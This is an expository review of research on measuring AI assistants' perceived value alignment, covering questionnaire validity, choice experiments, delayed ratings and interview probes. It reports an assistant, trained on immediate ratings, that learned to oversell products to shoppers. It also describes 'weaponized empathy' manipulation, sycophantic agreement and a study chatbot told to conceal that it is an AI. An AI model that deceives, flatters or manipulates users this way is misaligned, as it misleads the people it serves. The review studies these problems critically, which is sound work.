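Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All five manifestation items describe failures, so the researcher reverses them by subtracting each answer from 6. Each subscale score is the average of its items. The overall score is the average of the two subscale scores, so that the understanding subscale does not count for more just because it has more items.

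Suppose the woman who sent her friend the flattering message filled in the questionnaire that evening and again a week later. Her answers to the eight understanding items are the same both times (4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 2, 4 and 2, an average of 3.5), but her answers to the manifestation items change.

| Manifestation item (shortened) | That evening | Reversed | A week later | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
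| It prefers a different outcome | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Its reading of my input disappointed me | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| I reject the action it prefers | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It led me away from what I wanted | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The result did not match my aim | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **4.4** | | **2.4** |

Her overall score is (3.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 3.95 on the evening and (3.5 + 2.4) / 2 = 2.95 a week later. Neither number means much alone, because nobody has yet collected typical scores for assistants. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend using the scale only to compare systems, versions or points in time. They also recommend reporting the subscales separately, because different problems need different fixes. If understanding is high and manifestation is low, the system may understand what the user wants but lack the ability or permission to do it. That diagnosis would be wrong in the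 woman's case, since the assistant was able to write a frank message and did so.

Most studies would hand her the questionnaire straight after the conversation, and so would record only the higher score.

### How consistent the answers are

A scale is reliable if its scores contain little random error. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people answer the items of a scale consistently. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, it is approximately

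α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Alpha was 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding, both above the 0.70 that researchers usually regard as acceptable. For an alpha of 0.91, the formula implies an average correlation of about 0.66 among the five manifestation items, while for 0.89 it implies only about 0.50 among the eight understanding items. The understanding items are thus less strongly correlated with each other, and their alpha is high partly because there are more of them.

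Alpha also does not measure whether scores are stable over time. Hegemann and colleagues did not give anyone the questionnaire twice because, they reasoned, perceived alignment depends on the interaction and is not a lasting trait of the person. That is reasonable, but it leaves unknown how much scores change when the assistant and the conversation stay the same. If the woman's overall score fell by a point in a week, a researcher could not yet tell how much of the fall came from a change in her opinion and how much from measurement error.

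### Why two factors?

Standard rules for choosing the number of factors gave more than two. One rule keeps every factor that explains more variation than a single average item, which gave eight. Another keeps the factors that explain more variation than would be expected in random data, which gave six. Hegemann and colleagues relied instead on a plot of how much variation each factor explains. The second factor explained as much as 7.58 average items and the third only 2.57, after which the curve flattened. The researchers argue that when a large pool contains many items with similar meanings, the numerical rules pick up small clusters that are unstable and hard to interpret.

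This is a defensible choice for a short questionnaire, but the confirmatory study gives it less support than it seems to, because the team had already removed items that did not belong clearly to one of two factors. They dropped 56 of the 103 items in the factor analysis because those items were related to both factors. An item about whether a system both knows what matters to someone and acts on it would probably be dropped for the same reason, though it is close to what most people would mean by value alignment. At the confirmatory stage, the team also dropped the only item about whether the user can influence the system's decisions, which might matter to a user who cares about autonomy.

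The split between understanding and manifestation may also reflect the wording of the items, since all the manifestation items that survived are negative and all the understanding items are positive. In many questionnaires, negative and positive items form separate factors because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Someone who answered 4 to all 13 items would score 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, and would look like a user who felt understood but disliked what the system did. The team removed people who gave suspiciously long runs of identical answers, but that check would miss a milder tendency to agree. The one positively worded manifestation item was also the one that fitted badly. Researchers could settle this by writing a positive and a negative version of each item and checking whether the factors still divide by subject.

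Hegemann and colleagues defined perceived alignment as a match in values, goals and preferences, but the questionnaire's two factors, manifestation and understanding, do not correspond to those three levels. They explain that the manifestation items concern particular situations and so belong to the level of goals and preferences, while the understanding items are meant to capture users' inferences about whether a system shares their values. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. None of the 13 items contains the word "value", and respondents never say what their own values are.

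### Overlap with trust

A new scale should correlate with measures of related concepts, but not so closely that it measures the same thing as one of them. Psychologists call the second requirement discriminant validity. In a test of this requirement, 225 people rated a system on the new scale and completed existing scales for trust in automation, how creepy a technology seems, and general interest in technology.

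People who saw more alignment trusted the system more, with correlations of 0.64 for the manifestation subscale and 0.60 for the understanding subscale. They also found it less creepy (−0.54 and −0.45). General interest in technology was almost unrelated to either subscale (0.17 and 0.11), so the scale does not simply measure enthusiasm for technology.

The strongest correlation, 0.67, was between manifestation and trust in the system's reliability and competence. Hegemann and colleagues had predicted this, since both concern whether a system delivers the desired result. They also calculated a ratio that estimates how strongly two scales would correlate without random error. It was 0.76 for manifestation and reliability, below the 0.85 threshold above which researchers usually conclude that two scales measure the same thing.

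Manifestation is not quite the same as trust in reliability, but at a ratio of 0.76, each leaves only about 40% of the variation in the other unexplained. The method may account for some of the overlap, because people filled in all the scales in one sitting, about the same short scene, and a bad impression could have lowered every rating. A comparison with satisfaction would have been especially useful but is missing. Being disappointed by how a system interpreted one's input sounds much like being dissatisfied with the system. If the manifestation score mostly measured satisfaction, researchers could not use it to tell whether an assistant that people like also serves their values.

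### The careful car and the wrong London

A scale should also detect differences that researchers know exist. Hegemann and colleagues showed 658 people a better or a worse version of the same system and compared the ratings. In one pair of videos, filmed from inside a self-driving car, the car either waited for oncoming traffic to stop before turning left or made a risky turn. In the other pair, a chatbot planned a budget trip to London. The better version chose London, England, while the worse one chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

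The differences below are in standard deviations, so a difference of 1 means that the two versions' average ratings were as far apart as a typical rating is from the average.

| Comparison | Manifestation | Understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful car against risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Right London against wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 79% of the people who saw the careful car would give it a higher manifestation score than the average for the risky car. For understanding, about 59% would, where 50% would mean no difference. This difference between the subscales is the best evidence that they measure different things and don't differ only in wording. It also makes sense, because a passenger can see a dangerous turn without learning much about what the car understands.

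But both of the worse systems were incompetent, so a questionnaire about reliability would probably have distinguished them from the better ones too. In the case that motivates the scale, by contrast, an assistant competently refuses a thesis extension that the lecturer would have granted. Hegemann and colleagues point out that people can trust a system that pursues outcomes they would not endorse. To show that the scale measures alignment and not competence, researchers would need to compare two equally capable systems that differ only in their priorities.

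The respondents were also judging conversations they had not taken part in. They did not need a trip to London, so those who agreed that the chatbot had led them away from what they wanted were imagining someone else's wishes. Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios may leave out much of what happens in a long exchange, and recommend testing the scale on systems that people use. People who rate their own assistant know what they asked for and may have corrected the assistant along the way. But they may also have grown fond of it, or learned over months to ask only for things it does well.

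*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a design that could supply the missing test. Its 121 participants first completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, then got advice on dilemmas in which two values conflicted, such as achievement and caring for others. Each dilemma had four replies, which combined either decision with an argument from either value. Whether a reply counted as aligned depended on the participant's own questionnaire answers, so a difference in ratings between aligned and unaligned replies could not come from one reply being better written. If people gave higher scores on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to the replies that matched their own values, that would be much stronger evidence than the two Londons.

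### Feeling understood

Several of the understanding items could measure how human a system seems. Respondents rate whether it "understands things as a human would", whether it is aware of the meaning in the interaction, and whether it and they "have similar identities". A warm, chatty assistant with no idea what its user cares about might score better on all three than a terse one that had learned her priorities exactly. Three of the eight items come from an existing scale of perceived shared understanding between people and AI. Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that this idea overlaps with theirs but did not include that scale among their comparisons.

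They also produced a six-item version, which happens to avoid some of these problems. An algorithm picked the three items from each subscale that best reproduced the full score, without regard to content. It kept the understanding items about how the system's actions affect the user, why she prefers a certain action, and the world around them. It dropped those about human-like understanding, similar identities and taking her perspective, as well as the manifestation item about disappointment. The short scores correlate with the full ones at 0.98 for manifestation and 0.95 for understanding. But the team tested the short version on the same data they had used to build it, and its understanding score no longer reliably separated the careful car from the risky one.

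If developers trained assistants to score well on the understanding items, it would matter even more what those items measure. Hegemann and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A language model could read a conversation and fill in the questionnaire for the user, though nobody knows whether its answers would match the user's own. Or users could complete the short version themselves, and developers could train a model to predict their scores instead of which answers they prefer. The second method would at least ask users about something closer to alignment than their preferences. However, the team warns that an assistant trained this way may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand, and they want developers to combine the score with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression.

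Users' impressions of an assistant can also fail to reflect its influence on them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had people discuss a dilemma with one of three chatbots and measured their value priorities before and after. How participants rated the chatbots did not predict how far their priorities shifted. Participants did not use the Perceived Value Alignment Scale for these ratings, but the same problem could affect it. If a conversation moves a user's values towards an assistant's, she may truthfully report a close match that the assistant created.

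### Differences between groups of users

An average score can hide that an assistant suits some people better than others. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that demographic groups rated the same AI answers differently for toxicity and emotional awareness. Several of the understanding items cover something close to emotional awareness, so groups may well differ on those too.

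One possible explanation for such a gap is that the assistant might really fit one group's values less well. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compares language models' answers with those of people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey, and finds that the match varies between social groups as well as between countries. This is calculated alignment, which involves no judgement by users. The result also depends on what counts as a value. For most of the models, country explained notably less of the variation when the comparison used only Schwartz's questionnaire instead of a broader set of questions.

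Alternatively, the assistant might fit the groups equally well, but they might use the questionnaire differently. People in some cultures avoid the ends of a rating scale, and people who dislike the idea of a machine with an identity may reject the item about identity however well the assistant serves them. Psychologists test for this by checking whether each item relates to its factor in the same way in every group. Hegemann and colleagues surveyed only English speakers from the United States and Britain, and they call for studies in more cultures. Without such studies, a lower average in one country could mean either that the assistant serves people there less well or that they answer differently.

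## Choice tasks and delayed ratings

Questionnaires rely on users' own judgments of how well an assistant fits their values, usually collected once, right after the conversation. Researchers can check these judgments by comparing the reasons people give with the choices they make, and by asking for a second rating once users have had time to find out whether the answer was good.

### Which emails people want help with

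Some email programs offer to draft a reply before the user requests one, so their developers need to know when people want the help. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four factors: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important or a less important sender, and routine or novel. In one, a director wants the full quarterly portfolio summary for a review next week. In another, an analyst needs yesterday's slides again for a call that starts in a few minutes. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios. For each pair, they chose the scenario in which they would rather have an AI draft the reply and explained why, making 750 choices in total. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

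Sixteen emails make 120 possible pairs, so each pair came up only about six times. To turn these sparse choices into one ranking, Lai and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, the one that developers use to fit preference models. Here it gives each email i a positive strength π_i instead of a score, and the probability that people choose i over j is

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A strength is e raised to the power of the score. Suppose nine people choose between getting help with a quarterly summary and with a short status paragraph, and six choose the summary. The summary's strength is then twice the paragraph's. Four other people choose between the paragraph and a headcount figure, and three choose the paragraph, so the paragraph is three times as strong as the figure. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit both results exactly and predict that 6/7 of people, or 86%, would choose the summary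 over the headcount figure, although nobody made that comparison. The model can fill gaps like this because it assumes that everyone shares one ranking and departs from it only at random.

Lai and colleagues then measured how closely each factor correlated with the strengths, using Spearman's rho, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For effort, rho was 0.597, which means that high-effort emails ranked an average of 5.5 places above low-effort ones in a ranking of 16. Emails from important senders and routine emails each ranked 2.25 places above their counterparts (a rho of 0.244), a difference that could easily be chance. Urgent emails ranked no higher than non-urgent ones. Yet when people ranked the factors directly, urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06.

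To see what this would cost a developer, the team compared simple rules for predicting the choices. Each rule gives the factors fixed weights.

| Factor | Rho with choices | Weight from people's rankings | Weight from their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | about 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Effort | 0.597 | 30% | 55% |
| Important sender | 0.244 | 20% | 22.5% |
| Routine email | 0.244 | 10% | 22.5% |

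The rule based on people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. A rule with equal weights predicted 58.9%, and the rule based on choices 61.3%.

### A small gap, not an inversion

Participants ranked effort second, with an average rank of 2.18, just behind urgency at 2.06. Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", but that would require effort to have ranked last. Urgency and effort would have tied if three of the 50 participants who ranked urgency immediately above effort had reversed the two. People who felt comfortable with AI ranked them almost equally, with effort slightly ahead (2.05 against 2.08). Those who felt uncomfortable all put urgency first and gave effort an average rank of 3.25, so an inversion occurred only in that subgroup.

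The ranking question and the choice task may also have measured different things. The ranking question was about what makes "an email worth drafting", while the choice task was about which email people wanted an AI to draft. Someone can think that a deadline makes an email worth answering and still want help mainly with long ones. The survey form also listed urgency first and effort second, which could have led people with no strong view to rank them in that order.

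The evidence that urgency had no effect is also weak. With 16 emails, a rho of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. Because the model assumes one shared ranking, the correlation would be zero if half the participants wanted help with urgent emails and the other half wanted to handle those themselves. Urgency could also matter only in some situations. Urgent routine emails had an average strength of 0.477 and urgent novel ones 0.241, though the study was too small to establish that this difference was real.

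People's explanations raise a similar problem. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave for single choices, but in 66% of their summaries at the end. Accurate summaries could produce this increase, which Lai and colleagues read as evidence that people reconstruct their motives afterwards. Someone who mentioned urgency for three of her 15 choices (20%) would be right to include it in a summary of what she had considered.

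The difference of 3.6 percentage points amounts to 27 of the 750 choices, or roughly one extra correct prediction for every two people. It is statistically significant, but the team derived the winning weights from the same choices they used to test them. A machine-learning model scored 60.5% on choices excluded from its training data, which suggests that this overlap did not matter much. The ranking-based rule may also have done worse because of how it happened to assign weights, since it turned a near-tie between urgency and effort into 40% against 30%.

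Participants played a project manager at a technology company. None of them had a real deadline, and nobody received a draft. An imaginary call that starts in a few minutes doesn't put anyone under pressure, so the task may have understated urgency in particular. The study does support the claim that people want help with emails that are hard to write, but it is much less certain whether they are mistaken about this.

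### Vague questions and specific ones

Real conversations are a better test. In late 2023, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries how important qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity were in an AI model's answers. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer, then said how well their favourite had done on the same qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice.

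People's survey responses correlated only weakly with what they said about their actual choices. Kirk and colleagues list several possible reasons. People may find it hard to state preferences in general terms, or may want to impress the researchers. Someone who cares about safety may have found none of the AI answers safe, or may have talked about recipes, where safety hardly came up. Only the first reason involves a lack of self-knowledge. The team calls the ratings "contextual preferences" rather than "revealed preferences", because economists who use the second term assume that one can infer a person's preferences from their choices.

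In the survey, people rated the importance of values at 54 out of 100 on average, the lowest of the seven qualities that appeared in both stages. When they explained their choices, the average was 67. The researchers had asked them to devote two thirds of their conversations to their values or to controversial subjects, so people may have been answering about different situations.

Users' specific requests seem to predict their ratings better than their general priorities do. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM, people whose comments after a conversation asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. General priorities, such as helpfulness, did not predict these differences.

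It is still hard to learn an individual's preferences from her ratings. The typical participant had six conversations. Adding personal information improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points.

People may also know what they want but be unable to put it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then chose from 13 new pairs. An agent that saw only the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, while an agent that saw only the instructions matched 71%. Just two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. But when the researchers had an AI write the instructions in the same setting, those instructions did about as well as the full set of choices. So the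 information could be put into words, but participants struggled to do it. For a quarter of participants, though, the agent did better with instructions than with choices, so a developer who relied only on choices would serve those people worse.

### The same answer, delivered differently

Choices have their own distortions. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, if a model had already received the same question, the site randomly showed either a stored answer or a fresh one, to save money. Fresh answers appeared as the model wrote them, typically over about four seconds, while stored answers appeared in full in a fraction of a second.

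Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that faster answers were at a disadvantage, although the site's designers had expected the opposite. Among votes that picked a winner, reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The draw makes it unlikely that the stored answers were just worse. The team also compared results for 265 texts that had received such votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

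When the identical text appeared at once, voters were 12 points more likely to call it superficial, 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, and 23 points less likely to call it complete. They criticised the text and not its speed, which looks much like the shoppers who praised the stockings on the right without mentioning their position. However, voters picked these labels from a short list that did not include delivery, so the labels may show how people justified a vote more than what they believed.

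It is not clear why gradual text does better. People may give the chatbot credit for work they can see, or they may find the text easier to follow as it appears. Easier reading would benefit them even though the words are the same. The size of the effect is probably not typical. The draw applied only to questions that several visitors had asked, such as the capital of France, and the ten most common questions accounted for 62% of the answers in the study. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel may read more carefully.

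A developer who trained a preference model on these votes would have recorded the text and the winner, and would have had no way to tell that delivery had affected the result. Votes also missed something that users did care about. In 324,029 conversations with fresh answers, Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of slowness on who won. But each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%. If both chatbots are slow, the vote between them cannot reflect the delay, however annoying it is. (A user who asks nothing more may also have got what she needed, so fewer questions do not always mean a worse service.)

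### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Immediate ratings have a more serious problem when the value of an answer depends on what happens next. A user who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is rating her expectations, which an assistant can raise by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such ratings would teach an assistant to exaggerate.

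They trained two versions of a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. A larger language model played the customer and rated both versions. It rated one immediately after the conversation, and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television had the required resolution. With the delayed rating, overselling the television no longer raised the rating, because the assistant's claims could not change the television's features.

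The team then recruited 200 people. Each received a requirement, questioned one of the two assistants about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, which gave a measure of regret. The researchers also scored the outcome directly: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable item, and up to 1 for a suitable one, with less credit for overpaying. A person who paid $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 would score 0.8.

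| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the second assistant, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing. Among people who used the second assistant, first ratings correlated with the outcome score, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the first. Quick ratings seem to be informative only when the assistant is honest, which is a problem because honesty is one of the things a developer would want them to detect.

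This is the clearest case for trusting a later rating over an earlier one, partly because the researchers decided what the participants wanted. Everyone who needed a high-resolution television still needed one at the end, and only their knowledge of the facts had changed. The woman who sent her friend a flattering message had no such requirement to check it against, and her mood and her view of the friendship could also have changed in the week before she gave her second opinion.

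### Asking again in everyday life

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect people's second opinions on their own conversations. They built BITE, a Chrome extension that detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, including shopping, travel, homework and relationships. After such a conversation, it prompts the user to rate the answer's usefulness, clarity, accuracy and relevance, among other things, and how much she trusts it.

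When the user later opens an email in Gmail, the extension uses a language model to sort it into a topic. If the topic matches an earlier conversation, BITE divides the number of different words the two texts share by the total number of different words across both. A result above 0.5 triggers a second set of questions. For example, if the conversation contains 60 different words and the email 50, they must share at least 37, since 37 / (60 + 50 − 37) is 0.507. If the conversation contained 300 different words, the same email could not trigger the questions even if all 50 of its words appeared in the conversation, because the result would be only 0.17. A short booking confirmation could therefore easily fail to trigger the questions after a long conversation about where to travel.

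A matching email is only a hint about what the user did. She may have booked the trip the assistant suggested, booked a different one, or received an advertisement. BITE therefore shows her the original conversation again and asks whether it influenced her and whether she would now rate it differently.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3, while clarity ratings fell in 29 and rose in none.

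These figures suggest that people become more critical after they have used an answer, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues rightly treat them as exploratory. The 71 ratings are not independent, because a few people supplied many of them. The reported p-value of 0.068 is what the standard approximation for this test gives when four people change their ratings, all in the same direction. Trust was the only one of five measures to pass the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.045. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one result below that threshold about 23% of the time.

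The study also cannot show how often people in general change their minds. Of the captured conversations, 69% were about homework and very few were about relationships. The second questions appeared only when an email happened to match a conversation, and the extension did not capture conversations on phones. The repeated questions also affected people. One participant said they had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her. To separate the effect of being questioned from the effect of using the answer, researchers could pick some conversations at random and ask about them again after two days, whether or not an email had arrived.

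The study does show that the method is feasible, because people answered the second set of questions. The interviews also explain some of the changes in ratings. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. Another raised his ratings for an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. Both had learned more about whether the answer was right, but neither had changed what mattered to them, which BITE's ratings do not measure.

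### When two measures disagree

A gap between two measures does not show which one reflects the person's values. In the email study and the lottery experiment, the researchers scored every method by how well it predicted people's choices, which favours choices. A user who described her values perfectly but failed to act on them would count as not knowing what she wanted.

In the lottery experiment, choices had their largest advantage over instructions among people who were inconsistent in a particular way. For example, they might choose a certain prize over a gamble for a larger one, but prefer the gamble once both chances of winning had shrunk by the same factor. Leonard Savage made two choices that conflicted in a related way, and on reflection he reversed one of them. An agent that had learned from his first answers would have repeated the choice he came to reject. If he had chosen the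 same way in the experiment's second round, the agent's prediction would have counted as correct.

Later judgments do not automatically deserve more weight either. The shoppers' second rating does because they had learned a relevant fact and still wanted the same thing. If a person has learned nothing new, her second answer may differ only because her mood has changed or because someone has asked her to think critically.

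Lai and colleagues suggest showing users patterns in their behaviour, for example that 78% of their requests for help concern difficult emails and 12% urgent ones. They propose this to help users understand themselves, but it could also help researchers interpret a gap between users' stated preferences and their behaviour. A user who sees the figures might say that she had misjudged what she wanted. Or she might say that she had meant to use the assistant for urgent emails but kept forgetting. In that case, the developer should accept her stated preference and make the assistant easier to reach when she is in a hurry.

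## Interviews, probes and surveys of users

When a user's choices conflict with her stated wishes, a researcher can ask her why. A low rating does not show whether she found an answer false, preachy or irrelevant, but a follow-up question often can. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares the main questions and improvises the rest based on the person's answers. HCI researchers may also use a technology probe, a working piece of technology they give people mainly to see how they react. Probes are useful for studying values because people who struggle to describe what matters to them can still object when a machine describes it wrongly.

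### A month of texting with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) built a set of such probes, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Twenty people in their twenties first spent about a month texting "Day", a chatbot that ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to act like a good friend, have opinions, get bored, and never identify itself as an AI, but their instructions did not mention values. Participants had to complete at least eight five-minute sessions, but on average they chatted for more than three hours, about topics from rodeos to burnout. They also filled in the PVQ-RR, the 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, and each wrote three questions they would ask a potential friend.

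In a two-hour interview, participants then judged what AI models had made of their conversations. The probes covered three abilities:

- **Extraction.** Participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed with Day, sorted into areas of life such as work and leisure. They could click on a topic to see the messages behind it.
- **Embodiment.** Four AI personas answered five questions as if they were the participant. Two questions were about wealth and about community against individual freedom, and the other three were the participant's own. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing what the persona was based on.
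- **Explanation.** An AI filled in the PVQ-RR on the participant's behalf and gave a reason for every answer. Participants compared a chart of the results with a chart of their own answers, again without knowing which was which, and then read the reasons.

The personas' average ratings, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), were as follows.

| What the persona had to go on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
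|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| PVQ-RR scores only | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The random persona scored around the middle of the scale, partly because its answers were agreeable and vague enough to suit almost anyone. The persona with access to the conversations scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher, so participants were recognising something about themselves, though it might not have been their values. The rating covers both the views a persona expresses and how it talks, and Yun and colleagues found that participants commented most on style. A persona given only 19 numbers did nearly as well, and with 20 people the gap between the top two rows could easily be due to chance.

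### How well the AI guessed

When the AI filled in the questionnaire, it gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. These rates are less impressive when compared with guessing. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, and someone who guessed from how people usually answer would do better than that.

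Yun and colleagues also report kappa for each value, in a weighted version that penalises large misses more than small ones. It averages about 0.25 across the 19 values, where 0 is chance agreement, and the highest is 0.48, for humility. For self-direction of thought, the AI came within one point 75% of the time but kappa was only 0.01. Presumably nearly everyone said that forming their own opinions was important, so the AI could be close every time without being able to tell one participant from another. (The percentages for single values are all multiples of 1/63, which implies 21 people's answers to three items each, not 20. One extra person would change little.)

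The AI's scores, averaged by value, had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with participants' own. This figure has the same weakness, because if most people care more about their friends than about power, an AI could get a respectable correlation from that general pattern alone. The researchers could check this by comparing each AI profile with the other participants' answers. If the AI had learned about individuals, its profile of a person should fit that person's answers clearly better than it fits the others'.

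The AI tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from the models' training data. The conversations may also have contributed, since only 6% of their topics concerned culture. One participant rated the security of his country at 5, but the AI, answering for him, gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. People texting a new friend about their day mention their plans much more often than their family's customs, so an AI that takes an unmentioned topic to be unimportant to them will make them look more independent and less traditional than they are.

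The AI made other errors by reading too much into what people did say. It inferred that one man did not care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave a woman the top score for avoiding shame because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist, though she said she didn't much care what others thought of her.

But the interviews also showed that problems with the questionnaire caused some of the mismatches. One participant had misread several items. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. A third hesitated to agree that she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican. In a correlation, all three would count as mistakes by the AI. Another woman rated caring for nature at 5 and the AI gave it a 2, but both answers may have been right, because she conceded that she cared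 a lot but did little about it.

### Being convinced and being right

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may have thought so from the start. The biggest change was in agreement that chatbots were helpful for understanding one's own thoughts and feelings, which rose by about half a standard deviation.

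Specific evidence seems to have impressed people most. One man valued his country's stability but had never discussed it with Day. The AI inferred this from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he was struck that it gave him a 5 rather than a 6. Others recognised their own phrases, or saw links they had not made themselves between parts of their lives.

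However, a good explanation could also persuade people when the AI was probably wrong. The man whose interest in national security had never come up read the AI's reasoning and gave in: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He had learned only that he had not mentioned the subject to a chatbot, so his change of mind looks more like deference to a fluent argument than a correction. The participant who had misread the questionnaire also moved towards the AI's answers, but she was correcting a mistake and could point to the words she had misunderstood.

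People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In a 1949 paper, Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students the same personality sketch, which each believed was personal. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Participants in the Day study gave their topic maps a similar rating, 3.95 out of 5, for representing their values. Being convinced by a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, and weaker still after someone has read the AI's case for its own conclusions. The blind comparisons are better evidence because they included decoys. In those comparisons, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart of their own answers to the AI's. Yun and colleagues state that they studied perceived alignment, not actual alignment. They could test accuracy by checking whether the AI's profile predicts a participant's later choices better than her questionnaire does, or by having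 a close friend fill in the questionnaire about her.

Yun and colleagues also warn that feeling understood makes people easier to exploit. They call it "weaponized empathy" when an agent uses its apparent understanding of a person to deceive or steer her. An assistant could use the fact that the woman with two drafts values honesty to help her write a frank message, or to present an expensive subscription as the honest choice. They argue that people have ways of sensing another human's motives, but a chatbot's objectives are hidden in its training and it has no reputation or friendship to lose.

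The first half of that argument is weak, because people are poor at detecting lies. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time. The second half is stronger, because a friend who manipulates someone risks losing the friendship. The study does not show that understanding a person's values makes an AI more persuasive, since Day had no hidden aim and nobody tried to exploit the participants. The closest example is the man who gave in. Of the 20 participants, 14 said they did not feel uneasy seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 17 were worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

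### Noticing a conflict

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) examined how people notice conflicts with their values in everyday chatbot use. For about two weeks, 12 academic researchers who used chatbots as research assistants kept a diary of "misalignments", recording what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. They then met in four workshops, each about three hours long, to discuss why the misalignments had mattered.

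People rarely named values in their diaries. They wrote about invented sources, muddled figures, or code that the chatbot called "bulletproof" but that did not work. In the clearest conflict, a researcher asked for advice on protecting her study participants from distress, and the chatbot replied that excluding people in a mental health crisis did not fit her research approach. Another researcher asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. In the workshops, participants connected such incidents to values such as research integrity, care for people and sustainability.

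Arzberger and colleagues conclude that values become visible when something breaks down. The diaries fit this conclusion, but the method also encouraged it. The researchers defined misalignment as any response that "didn't quite fit the situation", which includes ordinary errors, and then asked participants which values were at stake. Someone annoyed by a false citation may just want a correct one. Participants often struggled to name the value involved in an incident. The researchers believe this is because values are hard to put into words, but some of the incidents may not have involved any.

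Most participants then rephrased the request, added examples or told the chatbot what to avoid, and one admitted to "a bit of angry wording". One started a new conversation so that earlier mistakes would not carry over. Others did nothing, and one said she had no interest in learning prompting tricks. When participants later imagined better ways to respond, some wanted controls, such as sliders for trading off values or a map showing which countries an answer drew on. Several also thought that deliberately not using the assistant was a legitimate response. Developers who want to learn from users' behaviour can't tell from the conversation alone whether someone left on principle or because they were satisfied.

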